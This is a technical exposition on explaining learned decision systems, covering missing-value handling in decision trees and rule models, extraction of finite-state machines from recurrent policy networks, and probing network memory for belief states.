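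The order of tests in a decision tree is often arbitrary. For one dataset on reoffending, McTavish and colleagues counted about 12,800 trees that performed close to the best, but these represented only about 2,100 different functions. Importance scores for the inputs can also depend on the order. For a function that outputs 1 only if two inputs are both 1, a common score rates the input tested second as twice as important as the one tested first. Swapping the tests therefore reverses the scores without changing the tree's output.

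*ExplAIner* (2026) takes a more general approach to explanations from incomplete inputs, with a query language for explaining classifiers. A query can take partial instances, which are inputs with some values left unspecified. The answer is another partial instance that satisfies the query, or "No" if there isn't one. "Rear fires" is a partial instance because it leaves the front sensor open. An unspecified value in an explanation could be anything without changing the output, but a missing sensor reading may matter because the sensor may have failed for a reason that affects which action is right.

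### Estimates, substitutes and default branches

If the front reading is missing and the rear sensor is silent, logic can't determine the action, and the system needs some other way to choose.

The most common method is imputation, which means filling the gap with an estimate, such as a constant like zero, the average of past values, or a prediction from the other inputs. Suppose the robot's software fills in "silent" for the missing reading. The path is then "front silent, rear silent, go", the same path it would have taken if both sensors had worked and the way ahead had been clear. The software ran every test on this path, but one test used a value that no sensor had measured. The main danger for anyone reading a trace is mistaking such an estimate for an observation.

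The estimate may also be least accurate when accuracy matters most. McTavish and colleagues note that imputation introduces bias when the chance of a value being missing depends on the value itself, beyond what the other inputs can predict. If the front sensor tends to cut out when something presses against it, most of its past readings will be "silent", and the software will fill in "silent" when there is an obstacle.

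*Prediction Models That Learn to Avoid Missing Values* (Stempfle, Matsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a decision tree for diagnosing cognitive impairment that begins with the result of a brain scan, which 77% of the patients never had. Filling in zero for the missing result sends these patients down the same branch as those whose scan was not positive. The tree still performs reasonably well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.74, probably because doctors had seen no need to scan most of the patients without a result. A trace would show the first step as a finding about the brain, when for most patients it reflects a doctor's decision not to order a scan.

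Surrogate splits, which go back to the tree-building method CART, replace the test rather than filling in the missing value. During training, the program learns a second test, on another input, that divides the cases in a similar way, and it uses this test when the first input is missing. The robot might use a bumper switch in place of the front sensor. A trace that names the switch is accurate, but a trace that lists only the branches would still record "front silent" when the robot had tested the switch. Neither trace would show how often the switch and the sensor agreed in training, or whether they still do. McTavish and colleagues' warning about bias also applies to surrogate splits.

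*XGBoost* (2016) describes a widely used program that adds up the outputs of many trees and gives each node a default branch for missing values. During training, the program tries sending the cases with a missing value down each branch and keeps the one that fits the data better. A trace can accurately record "no front reading, default branch taken", but the tree doesn't contain the reason for that default, which lies in the training data. The program also treats any value absent from a sparse data file as missing. If the file leaves out zeros to save space, a true zero takes the same branch as an unknown value.

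### Models trained to need fewer missing values

Another approach is to train the model so that it seldom needs a missing value. *MINTY* (Stempfle and Johansson, 2023) does this with rules that each add a number to a score and whose conditions are joined by "or". A rule is true if at least one of its conditions is observed and true, false if all of them are observed and false, and otherwise undecided. The robot's "front fires or rear fires" is likewise true if one sensor fires, even when the other reading is missing, but it is false only if both sensors are read and neither fires.

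In their example, a model predicts how a cognitive test score will change over two years for a patient called Anna. Higher scores mean worse cognition. The first rule adds 4 because another of her test results is low. The second subtracts 5.2 because her level of one protein is low, and it applies even though a second protein measurement is missing. The third adds 3 if she is married, but her marital status wasn't recorded, so the model treats the rule as false and adds nothing. The total is −1.2, a slight improvement. The trace is short and readable, but the prediction would change to +1.8, a decline, if the record showed that Anna was married.

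Training penalises rules that are often undecided, to make such cases rarer. Stempfle and Johansson measure reliance, the share of cases in which computing the output requires a missing value. On data about Alzheimer's disease, a strong penalty cut reliance from 40% to zero, while R², the share of variation the model accounts for, fell only from 0.64 to 0.62. XGBoost reached an R² of 0.58 with a reliance of 55%, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. On house prices, where the researchers deleted 10% of the values at random, removing all reliance lowered R² from 0.72 to 0.46. On life expectancy, R² fell from 0.91 to 0.00 because no rule could be decided for every case, so the model could only predict a constant.

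On the Alzheimer's data, MINTY with a moderate penalty dropped two rules because their inputs were often missing. An input that the model leaves out may therefore still be related to the disease.

Stempfle and colleagues extended the penalty to trees. Their method discourages a split on an input that is missing for many of the training cases that reach that node. In the diagnosis example, the resulting tree first splits on the patient's age, then on the cognitive test score for patients over 65. It uses the scan only for those with low scores, who have all had one. It needs no missing values, and its area under the curve is 0.73 instead of 0.74. They compared several models on four datasets, covering dementia (ADNI), credit risk (FICO), life expectancy (LIFE) and high blood pressure (NHANES). Each cell gives the area under the curve, multiplied by 100, followed by reliance:

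| Model | ADNI | FICO | LIFE | NHANES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tree, gaps filled with zero | 72.7 / 11.7% | 73.8 / 5.7% | 92.2 / 18.3% | 82.3 / 0.1% |
| Tree trained to avoid missing values | 74.1 / 0.1% | 73.8 / 5.7% | 89.7 / 12.3% | 82.4 / 0.0% |
| MINTY | 70.6 / 1.3% | 76.6 / 22.8% | 96.2 / 21.9% | 81.9 / 0.3% |
| XGBoost | 79.0 / 60.9% | 78.4 / 69.3% | 98.2 / 56.1% | 84.8 / 95.7% |

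XGBoost is the most accurate of these four models on every dataset, but it uses missing values in more than half of all cases. Some of that reliance is avoidable, since a similar set of boosted trees trained with the penalty scored 78.5 on ADNI with a reliance of 1.6%. The gain is modest for single trees because an ordinary tree tests few inputs on each path and already avoids most missing values.

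Reliance can overstate how much an action depends on a missing value. For trees, it counts every case in which the path tests a missing input, even if the test is redundant. For example, the robot with no front reading and a firing rear sensor would count as relying on a missing value, although no front reading could change its action.

Training can't remove reliance on missing values when they go missing at random. If a model uses an input in every decision and that input is missing 10% of the time, reliance is at least 10%, whatever order the tree runs its tests in. A tree that avoids missing values depends on the pattern of gaps in its training data. If a clinic changes its rules on who gets a scan, the tree may start testing values that are no longer available.

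### What a complete record contains

For each input, a complete record has to state whether the system observed the value or filled it in, and by what method. It should also state whether the action would survive other values. This is the record for the robot with a missing front reading and a silent rear sensor:

| Input | Value used | Origin | Action if the value were different |
|---|---|---|---|
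| Front sensor | silent | no reading; software filled in a constant | stop |
| Rear sensor | silent | observed | stop |

The path is still "front silent, rear silent, go", but a reader can now see that the robot moved because of an assumption. If the rear sensor had fired, the front sensor's row would have "stop" in the last column as well, and the assumption would have been harmless.

In a tree, the program can fill in the last column with the same kind of walk that finds redundant tests, following both branches wherever an input is missing. When several inputs are missing, it has to vary them together, because changing two estimates at once may change the action even if changing either one alone doesn't. For a score like Anna's, it can add up the rules with each undecided rule counted first as true and then as false, which gives −1.2 and +1.8. If the action changes under other values, the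 reader also needs some idea of how likely those values were. Multiple imputation, which combines the results of several estimates, can provide this if the program keeps the separate results.

When the program acts, it has to record where each value came from. Once it has filled in a missing reading as "silent", the stored inputs look the same as those from a working sensor. One extra bit per sensor, marking whether a reading arrived, is enough to tell them apart.

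## Extracting a state machine from a trained recurrent network

Unlike a finite-state controller, a trained recurrent network has no rules that an evaluator can look up, even when it does the same job. The evaluator can instead build a state machine that acts like the network and read the machine's rules. Some of these machines are small enough to draw on one page, but the evaluator still has to work out how accurately the machine describes the network.

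### What the network carries from step to step

Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, divide the work of a recurrent policy into three operations. The network reduces the observation oₜ to a list of features fₜ. It combines these features with its old hidden vector to get a new one, hₜ, and then chooses an action from the new vector:

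hₜ = δ(hₜ₋₁, fₜ) and aₜ = γ(hₜ)

A Moore machine follows the same two rules, with a node in place of hₜ. But it has a finite number of nodes, while hₜ can be any list of real numbers. In the networks that Koul and colleagues trained on Atari games, hₜ has 32 numbers, and probably no two steps of a run would give the same 32. Training doesn't assign a meaning to any of the 32 positions, and each update can mix all of them.

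Some of this detail must be irrelevant to the actions. As *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) points out, if two input sequences leave a network with exactly the same hidden vector, any further input will affect it in the same way. An evaluator can therefore treat the two sequences as one state. In practice the vectors are usually close but not equal, so every extraction method needs a way to decide which vectors count as the same. If it gets this wrong, it merges sequences that the network would later treat differently.

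### Clusters and queries

The idea is older than modern deep learning. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) credits Giles and colleagues with the first such method, in 1991 and 1992. Their networks read strings of symbols and accepted or rejected each one according to a grammar. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, describe the recipe that most work of the 1990s followed:

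1. Run the network on many strings, record the hidden vector after every symbol, and sort the vectors into groups.
2. Treat each group as a state, and draw an arrow for each symbol that takes the network from one group to another.
3. Merge states that no further input could tell apart.

The simplest way to form groups is to cut the range of each hidden number into intervals. With two intervals, the vector (0.6, 0.4, 0.2) becomes (1, 0, 0). This gives 8 possible groups for three numbers and about 10¹⁵ for fifty. Clustering programs avoid this growth, but someone usually has to choose the number of clusters. If there are too few, one cluster can contain two states that lead to different clusters on the same input. The cluster then seems to behave at random, although the network is deterministic. Wang and colleagues handled such conflicts by keeping only the most frequent transition, which favours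 common cases over rare ones.

These methods assume that a network trained on a language with a finite-state description will arrange its hidden vectors in clusters that match the smallest machine for that language. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) calls this the clustering hypothesis. Casey proved in 1996 that a network must form these clusters if it learns such a language robustly. The proof does not cover a network that has learned to play a video game, for which there may be no small machine to find.

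Kolen objected in 1994 that hidden vectors starting close together can move apart exponentially, so any grouping of them may eventually fail. Wang and colleagues tested this by starting networks from random hidden values. The starting values had very little effect on the machines extracted for the seven Tomita grammars, a standard set of simple rules about strings of 0s and 1s.

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, replaced the fixed grouping with queries to the network. Their method uses L\*, a 1987 algorithm that learns a state machine by querying a teacher, and makes the network the teacher. The network classifies particular strings as acceptable or not, and L\* uses the answers to propose a machine. Checking whether that machine is correct is much harder, so the method compares it with a coarse grouping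 of the network's hidden vectors. When the machine and the grouping disagree about a string, the method runs the string through the network. If the result contradicts the proposed machine, L\* revises the machine. Otherwise, the grouping is too coarse, and the method splits it further.

For each of the seven Tomita grammars, the method recovered the correct machine from a trained network in under two seconds. Another method, which divides the range of each hidden value into two intervals, often produced more than 60,000 states on the networks tested, and its extraction was still incomplete after 1,000 seconds.

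These networks give one output per string and read symbols from a small alphabet, whereas a policy has to act at every step and its observations may be images. Automata researchers are still working on how to handle such large input spaces. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) extracts machines that can read very large or even infinite alphabets. Koul and colleagues took a different approach and made the network itself discrete.

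### Quantized bottleneck insertion

The method uses an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its own input after passing it through a narrow middle layer. In a quantized bottleneck network, each unit in the middle layer can only be −1, 0 or +1. Four such units allow 3⁴ = 81 different codes, and eight allow 6,561.

Before rounding, each unit passes its value through the function

φ(x) = 1.5 tanh(x) + 0.5 tanh(−3x)

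The usual choice, tanh(x), is steep around zero, so training would seldom leave a unit close enough to zero to round to 0. The function φ is flat there, which makes 0 easier to reach. Rounding also blocks the gradients that training depends on, so Koul and colleagues use an approximation that passes them through as if there were no rounding.

The whole procedure has six steps:

1. Run the trained policy and record its features and hidden vectors.
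2. Train one autoencoder to reproduce the features and another to reproduce the hidden vectors.
3. Insert them into the policy. The features now pass through one code on their way to the recurrent unit, and the hidden vector passes through the other on its way to the next step.
4. If performance has dropped, fine-tune the modified network until its action probabilities match those of the original. Koul and colleagues found this more stable than training it to match only the chosen action.
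5. Run the modified network and tabulate every transition: the old memory code, the feature code, the new memory code and the action.
6. Minimise the table by merging memory states that lead to the same behaviour, and by merging observation codes that always have the same effect.

The older methods produced a machine separate from the network. Here the codes are part of the running network, so up to step 5 the table records states that the modified network passes through. The modified network differs from the original because reconstruction is imperfect and fine-tuning changes the weights. The table is also incomplete because it contains only the combinations that occurred in the recorded runs.

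### Tests with known answers

To find out whether the method recovers the right machine, Koul and colleagues needed tasks for which they knew it in advance. They built a family of small POMDPs called Mode Counter Environments. At each step the environment is in one of four hidden modes, and the agent has to take the action that belongs to that mode. The observation is a number between 0 and 1. When it is informative, the quarter of the range it falls in identifies the mode, and otherwise it is random. Three versions require different kinds of memory:

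- In Amnesia, every observation is informative, so the agent needs no memory.
- In Blind, no observation is informative, but the modes follow a fixed sequence that the agent can learn and count through.
- In Tracker, a mode can last several steps and only the first observation of each mode is informative. The agent has to remember the mode and count the steps until the next useful observation.

They trained a network with eight hidden units on each version until it always chose correctly. They then extracted machines with a memory bottleneck of four or eight units and a feature bottleneck of four or eight units, which made four combinations per version.

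All four Amnesia machines had four states and four observations, and each observation led to the same state regardless of the previous state. All four Blind machines had ten states and only one observation symbol, so the input could not affect them. All eight match the correct machines exactly. Three of the four Tracker machines, which have ten states and four observations, also match exactly.

The remaining Tracker run, with four units in both bottlenecks, ended with 50 states and a score of 98%, which fine-tuning did not improve. The network scored perfectly with either bottleneck alone, so Koul and colleagues attribute the failure to the combined errors of the two. The network had learned a task that needs ten states, and the extraction added the other 40. An evaluator who didn't know how many states the task needs might have taken the 98% as success and the 50 states as evidence that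 the network's memory was complicated.

The same thing happened with one of the Tomita grammars, which accepts strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s. A memory bottleneck of eight units produced a machine with 115 states and 96% accuracy, while one of sixteen units produced the correct four states and 100% accuracy. Repeating the extraction with a larger bottleneck is therefore an easy check. If the number of states drops sharply, the extra states came from the smaller bottleneck rather than the network.

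### Six Atari games

Nobody knew the right machines for the Atari games. The input was an 80×80 greyscale image, and the bottlenecks had to be much larger, with 64 or 128 units for memory and 100 or 400 for features. Koul and colleagues again tried four combinations, and the ranges below cover all of them:

| Game | Network's score | Machine's score | States before minimising | States after | Observations after |
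|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373–383 | 3–4 | 10–12 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 26–49 | 24–33 | 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 97–100 | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 | 79–119 |
| Breakout | 773 | 377–423 | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 | 27–30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,040–1,430 | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 | 27–35 |

The smallest Pong machine gets the maximum score with three states, one for each action, and ten observation symbols. As in Amnesia, the observation alone determines the next state. Bowling resembles Blind. Its machine has only one observation symbol, so it plays a fixed opening sequence and then repeats a loop of actions, whatever is on the screen. This is called open-loop control, because the action depends only on the time step. Koul and colleagues note that watching the policy play doesn't make this obvious. The Freeway machine goes up at every step.

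In Breakout, the score fell from 773 to 423 at best. After clearing the first board, the player has to press the fire button to continue. The original network had learned to do this, but the network with the bottlenecks never pressed the button, so the game timed out. Koul and colleagues traced the lower scores in Breakout and Space Invaders to poor reconstruction in rare parts of the game.

An autoencoder is trained to keep its total error low over all the recorded states, and a situation that comes up once in a long game contributes almost nothing to that total. Adding random actions had made the recordings more varied, but that wasn't enough. One missing button press would barely change the share of matching actions, but it showed up when scores were compared too. A trace from this machine could be accurate for the whole first board and still leave out an action the original network needed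 to reach its score of 773.

### When a smaller machine is harder to understand

Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021), two of whom had helped develop the method, argue in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* that the last step, minimisation, can hide what a policy is doing. Minimisation merges any states it can without changing the machine's recorded behaviour, regardless of what those states mean in the game. In their minimal machine for Ms. Pac-Man, four very different scenes lead out of the same state: an early one with most of the rewards still on the board, one with no ghost nearby, one with a ghost very close, and one from near the end.

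In an extreme case from the game Boxing, minimisation makes a policy that follows a fixed sequence look like one that reacts to the screen. The unminimised machine has 1,097 states and no decision points, which are states where the next state depends on the observation. The minimised machine has 14 states, all of them decision points. This can happen because each state in the original sequence was recorded with only one observation, so the algorithm can merge two distant states that share an action if their observations differ. The observation then determines which state comes next, as the position in the sequence did before.

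Koul and colleagues concluded that their Pong network needed no memory, while Danesh and colleagues found that a similar network needed no observations. Both can be right because the game was deterministic. If every run of a policy unfolds in the same way, the frame and the time step can each be inferred from the other, so an extracted machine can rely on either one. The machines therefore don't show which one the original network used.

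Danesh and colleagues start from the unminimised machine and simplify only the drawing. They replace each unbranched run of states with one arrow labelled with the run's length, and they unroll loops that the policy goes round only once per visit. They also merge parallel arrows between the same two states, and they collapse the periods at the start and end of a game when actions have no effect. These changes leave the policy the same and keep the decision points visible.

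In one Pong machine with 384 states, this left a single decision point to examine. The machine reached it once per round and then entered one of three loops. To find out what the choice depended on, Danesh and colleagues compared the frames that led to different loops and computed which pixels accounted for the difference. The frames were almost identical, and the machine was branching on a tiny difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds. The important pixels were around the ball and the tips of the paddles, so the choice could be mistaken for good strategy.

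They then tested whether the branches mattered, using what they call functional pruning. At each decision point they remove one branch at a time, starting with the least used, and send the machine down the most common branch instead. If the score holds up, the branch stays out. In Pong a single loop was enough for the full 21 points. These are some of their results:

| Task | States | Decision points | Decision points after pruning | Score before and after pruning | States in the minimal machine |
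|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 630 | 5 | 0 | 60, 60 | 4 |
| Boxing | 1,097 | 0 | 0 | 100, 100 | 14 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 895 | 34 | 0 | 3,060, 3,080 | 9 |
| CartPole | 7 | 6 | 2 | 500, 500 | 3 |
| Lunar Lander | 1,389 | 249 | 230 | 204.9, 197.3 | 19 |

In all seven Atari games studied, pruning removed every decision point without lowering the score, leaving a fixed sequence of actions. The same happened with networks trained by a different learning algorithm. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart from random starting positions, two decision points remained after pruning. The machine uses them to push left until the pole's velocity passes a threshold, then push right.

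Pruning changes the policy, so a pruned machine is not a trace of the original. The observations that pruning removes made no difference to the score, but they may still have affected the action. Danesh and colleagues compare this to a driver who chooses between two equally good routes by checking whether the temperature is an odd or even number. The temperature doesn't help the driver reach the shop, but a faithful trace has to include it because it determined the route.

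The approach works less well when the environment is more random. In Lunar Lander, most of the decision points remained, and although distance to the ground was usually the most important feature, Danesh and colleagues could not describe the policy concisely. In Atari games with added randomness, different episodes passed mostly through different states, so they had little structure in common. Danesh and colleagues suggest that either their quantisation is inadequate or the networks store many separate scripts and follow whichever fits best. If the second explanation is right, no extraction method could find a small machine.

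An extracted machine is also easier to interpret if its states have a meaning from the start. *Program Machine Policy* (Lin, Lee and colleagues, 2023) builds a policy from short, readable programs for an agent in a grid world, and trains a network only to switch between them. It then uses Koul and colleagues' method to extract the switching rules, so each state in the resulting machine corresponds to one of these programs.

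### Extracting a controller to verify it

State machines are useful for evaluating policies as well as explaining them. Even with a complete model of the environment, researchers generally can't calculate exactly how well a recurrent policy will perform, so they estimate it by simulation. If the policy is a finite-state controller, a program can compute its exact performance from the model. *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (Carr, Jansen and Topcu, 2020) uses recurrent networks to find policies that a program can check against a formal specification. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) scales up this idea in a system called LEXPOP.

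LEXPOP trains a recurrent network by reinforcement learning in a fast simulator of a known POMDP. It then samples about a million steps of the network's behaviour, recording only observations and actions, and builds a controller from these records in one of two ways.

The Alergia algorithm learns automata from examples. It arranges the sampled histories in a tree, where histories with the same beginning share a branch. It then merges points in the tree if a statistical test finds no difference between the actions that follow them. In the tiger problem, "left, right" and "right, left" both return the net count to zero, and the lead-by-two agent acts the same way after either, so Alergia should merge them. With enough data, Alergia converges on the controller underlying the network's behaviour, if there is one. The user can't easily control how many nodes it produces.

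The alternative is to train a second network whose memory can only be one of N nodes, with N chosen in advance. At each step this surrogate computes a score for every node, p. Picking a node at random according to these scores would block the gradients, so during training it uses a smooth approximation called Gumbel-softmax:

y = softmax((p + g) ÷ τ)

Here g is random noise and τ is a temperature that falls during training. At a high temperature, y is a blend of several nodes. As τ approaches zero, y approaches a choice of one node, made with the right probabilities. The surrogate learns to predict the original network's recorded actions. Afterwards, LEXPOP feeds it every combination of node and observation and records the probabilities it gives for each action and each next node in a complete table.

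The last step is exact evaluation. Together, the controller and the POMDP form a Markov chain whose states are pairs of a world state s and a node n. If z is the observation in state s, the chain moves from (s, n) to (s′, n′) with probability

δ(n′ | n, z) × Σₐ γ(a | n, z) T(s, a, s′)

where γ gives the controller's action probabilities and δ its node probabilities. A model checker, a program that computes properties of such chains, can then work out the controller's expected reward or its probability of reaching a target. Hudák and colleagues used one called Storm.

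They compared the results with SAYNT, a leading planner that searches for controllers using the full model. LEXPOP trained each network for about 23 minutes and extracted a controller in two to eight, and SAYNT had 30 minutes. The table gives averages over the middle half of ten runs for LEXPOP, and higher values are better:

| Problem | World states | Observations | SAYNT | Network (simulated) | Alergia (nodes) | Surrogate with 3 nodes |
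|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rocks-16 | 11,000 | 2,700 | −36.91 | −48.17 | −51.49 (6) | −48.70 |
| network-5-10-8 | 117,000 | 3,700 | −16.12 | −12.56 | −13.76 (11) | −12.71 |
| evade-n17 | 314,000 | 158,000 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.85 (4) | 0.84 |
| drone-2-8-1 | 520,000 | 889 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 (5) | 0.58 |

On evade-n17, the network reaches its target with an estimated probability of 0.85, compared with 0.84 for a three-node controller. The planner SAYNT does better on rocks-16, a small problem where full knowledge of the model is an advantage. Most of the gap there comes from the network, which was more than 11 points behind SAYNT. Extracting a three-node controller from the network widened the gap by only about half a point.

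Like the three-node controller for *avoid*, the one for evade-n17 is not easy to read. With three nodes and 158,000 observations, its table has about 474,000 rows, each with two sets of probabilities. Decision trees like those of Azeem and colleagues might shorten the table, but they help most when many rows have exactly the same output, and probabilities from a neural network seldom match exactly.

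Hudák and colleagues set three as the upper limit for these problems and designed the surrogate to rely on its memory as little as possible, so the number doesn't measure the original network's memory either.

The memory limit starts to matter on harder problems. Hudák and colleagues also looked for a single controller that performs well across a whole family of POMDPs, judged by its worst case. One family, avoid-large, has 7,056 members, and the surrogate could use up to ten nodes. As training improved the network, the extracted controllers fell further behind it. To find out why, they trained a surrogate without the discrete layers, so that it could carry continuous numbers from step to step. This version matched the original network. They conclude that the memory limit causes the gap, rather than the way they trained the surrogate. The test does not show how many nodes would be enough,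 or whether any practical number would be.

### What a guarantee about the machine covers

Storm's result for evade-n17 is exact, but it applies to the extracted controller. The network's 0.85 is an estimate from simulated runs. If an engineer installs the controller, the guarantee covers the system in use, as long as the model of the environment is right. Each step can also be looked up in the controller's table. Nobody needs to explain the network in that case, because it was only used to find the controller. If the engineer installs the network because it performs slightly better, the guarantee does not apply.

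Two policies with similar values can still act differently. If two routes lead to the target with the same probability, the network may take one and the controller the other. Their values would be equal, but a trace of the controller would predict the wrong moves for the network. Even a controller that matched every action would not explain the network's memory, because LEXPOP does not use the hidden vectors. *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction* (2018) calls such methods pedagogical, as opposed to compositional methods, which build their rules from the hidden layers. Before sampling the network's behaviour, Hudák and colleagues also removed actions that the problem's rules forbid, so their controllers imitate a slightly edited version of the policy.

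Wang and colleagues found that some finite-state machines extracted from low-capacity networks were more accurate on long strings than the networks were, although the machines were not entirely correct. A finite-state machine can follow its rules for any length of input, while a network's hidden vector may drift. If someone verified such a machine and reported the result as a property of the network, they would hide the network's errors on long strings.

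Extraction can still establish facts about the original network when the evaluator runs that network to check them. Weiss and colleagues trained a network to recognise simple email addresses, and it made no errors on 40,000 training strings or 2,000 test strings. Their extraction method found no usable state machine in 400 seconds, and its last proposal, with 134 states, did little better than chance on the training strings. But the method did find several strings with no @ sign that the network accepted. These errors are certain because Weiss and colleagues ran the strings through the network itself.

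## Reading what a network's memory holds

Extraction replaces the network with a state machine, and the evaluator must then check how closely the two agree. An evaluator can instead keep the network, record its hidden vector at every step of many runs, and measure what information the recordings contain. The natural quantity to look for is the belief, because it is all an optimal policy needs and the evaluator can calculate it exactly in a small problem.

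### Fitting a linear probe

A probe is a simple model that an evaluator trains to read a quantity from a network's internal activations. A linear probe can only multiply the numbers in the hidden vector hₜ by fixed weights and add them up, so its estimate of the belief is

b̂ₜ = W hₜ + c

where W is a table of weights and c is a list of constants. The restriction is deliberate, since a more powerful probe could work out the belief by itself from any record of the inputs.

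Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, used probes on networks that learned a task designed for mice. A mouse smells an odour and receives a drop of liquid 1.2 to 2.8 seconds later. In a harder version, 10% of trials have no reward, so the odour no longer settles whether one is coming. Hennig and colleagues divided time into steps of 200 milliseconds, which gave 25 hidden states, and trained recurrent networks with 50 units to estimate how much reward lay ahead. The training data contained odours and rewards but no beliefs. Their procedure has five steps:

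1. Run the trained network on many trials and record its hidden vector at every step.
2. Calculate the belief from the same observations and attach it to each vector as a label.
3. Find the weights that make the squared difference between the estimates and the labels as small as possible.
4. Test the probe on runs that played no part in the fitting.
5. Do the same with an untrained network of the same size, and compare the scores.

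On held-out trials of the harder version, the probe accounted for 67% of the variation in the beliefs, compared with 41% for untrained networks. In the easier version the figures were 61% and 38%. Training made the hidden vectors more like beliefs, but untrained networks already reached more than half of each score.

An untrained network can score this well because its random connections keep traces of recent inputs, and a linear fit can combine those traces into a rough belief. When Hennig and colleagues chose the strength of the random connections well, estimates of future reward read from untrained networks were almost as good as those from trained ones. A test of how the memory changes over time separated the two kinds of network better. With no further input, the belief takes longer to return to its resting value after an odour than after a reward. Every trained network showed this difference,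 but untrained networks did not show it reliably.

The fourth step needs whole runs, because neighbouring time steps in a run are so alike that a probe could score well on them by memorising. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) probes the memory of a controller for unmanned aircraft, fitting each probe on runs from 250 random seeds and testing it on runs from 250 others. The paper also gives a reason to distrust low scores. After a human operator has taken over and handed back control, a probe fitted on uninterrupted flights may score poorly because the network has lost the information or because it now encodes the same information differently. Fitting a separate probe to the interrupted flights helps distinguish the two.

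High scores also need careful interpretation. In the tiger problem, an agent could run the plan graph and store its current node in five units, one of which is on at any time. A linear probe with the weights 0.03, 0.15, 0.50, 0.85 and 0.97 would read the belief from these units perfectly, although the agent never calculates a probability, because the probabilities are in the probe's weights. The score shows that someone could compute the belief from the memory, which is a weaker claim than that the agent computes it.

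### Measuring shared information in bits

Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity narrows down another. If a treasure is equally likely to lie up or down and a hidden vector settles which, the vector carries one bit about the treasure. If the vector is the same in both cases, it carries none. For two quantities x and y, the definition is

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) ÷ (p(x) p(y))]

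The fraction compares how often x and y occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated. Unlike a linear probe's score, the result doesn't depend on the form of the relationship.

In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) measured the mutual information between hidden vectors and beliefs while agents learned to act. They trained networks with five types of recurrent unit, four times each, to estimate the long-term reward of every action given the history. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate.

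One of their environments, the T-Maze, is a corridor that ends in a crossroads. The first observation indicates whether the treasure is up or down, and the agent has to remember this direction until it reaches the crossroads. In another, Mountain Hike, the agent gets only a noisy reading of its altitude and has to find the summit. Nobody can calculate the exact belief there, so Lambrechts and colleagues approximated it with a set of sampled positions.

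They couldn't apply the formula directly to lists of real numbers, so they used an estimator called MINE. It trains an extra network, T, to give high scores to true pairs of hidden vector and belief and low scores to randomly shuffled pairs. The average score of the true pairs, minus the logarithm of the average of e^T over the shuffled ones, is a lower bound on the mutual information. Training raises this bound. With natural logarithms, dividing the bound by ln 2 converts it to bits.

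In a T-Maze with a corridor of length 50, there are 102 states in which the agent still has to act, so the hidden vector can carry at most log₂ 102 ≈ 6.67 bits of information about the state. The best policies reached an estimated 6.5 bits, and no network with less than 5 bits obtained the maximum reward. Agents with more information generally earned more reward, with a rank correlation between 0.62 and 0.67 in all the settings except Mountain Hike, where it was 0.30. Information and reward both rise during training, which would produce some correlation even if neither depended on the other.

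The total can be high even when the network has lost the first observation. The 102 states are 51 positions, each with two possible places for the treasure, so a network that tracked its position perfectly but had lost that observation would still have 5.67 bits. It would have to guess which way to go at the crossroads. Tracking position does help with the training objective, because the value of an action depends on the distance to the treasure when later rewards count for less.

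To separate useful information from the rest, Lambrechts and colleagues added variables that drifted at random and had no effect on the reward. The agent also received noisy readings of these. During training, the information about the belief over the relevant variables rose, while the information about the irrelevant ones fell, though not to zero. With four irrelevant variables in the T-Maze, the network still carried more bits about them than about the maze, because there was more to know about them. An evaluator who looked only at the finished network could conclude that its memory was mainly for the irrelevant variables, so the direction of change during training is better evidence of what the memory is for.

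These measurements apply to the histories that the agent's own policy produces. When Lambrechts and colleagues made the agents take more random actions, the information in the hidden vectors dropped, although it still rose over training.

*ALER* (2026) probes a T-Maze agent separately for the first cue and for the turn it calls for, which rules in the maze can change. With the hardest combination of rules, a probe of the agent's hidden state at the junctions recovered the cue with a score of 0.98 but the required turn with only 0.70. The agent had kept the cue but had difficulty combining it with the rules. On successful episodes alone, the score for the required turn rose to 0.87. But the agent took the required turn in those episodes, so the probe may have been detecting its choice of action rather than a memory of the rule.

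### The shape of a set of beliefs

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) predicted in more detail what a probe should find. They trained small transformers to predict the next symbol in sequences generated by hidden Markov processes, which are like POMDPs without actions or rewards. In these processes, a hidden state changes at random and emits a symbol at each step.

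One process, Mess3, has three hidden states and emits the symbols A, B and C. Before any symbol arrives, each state has a probability of one third. These are the beliefs after a few short sequences, calculated from the probabilities that Shai and colleagues give for the process:

| Sequence | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| A, A | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
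| A, B | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.05 |
| B, A | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.05 |

Unlike growls in the tiger problem, the symbols don't cancel, and their order affects the result. Because the three probabilities add up to one, each belief is a point in a triangle where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each symbol maps the triangle onto a smaller, distorted triangle inside it. Longer sequences repeat this mapping, so the possible beliefs form a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller copies of itself.

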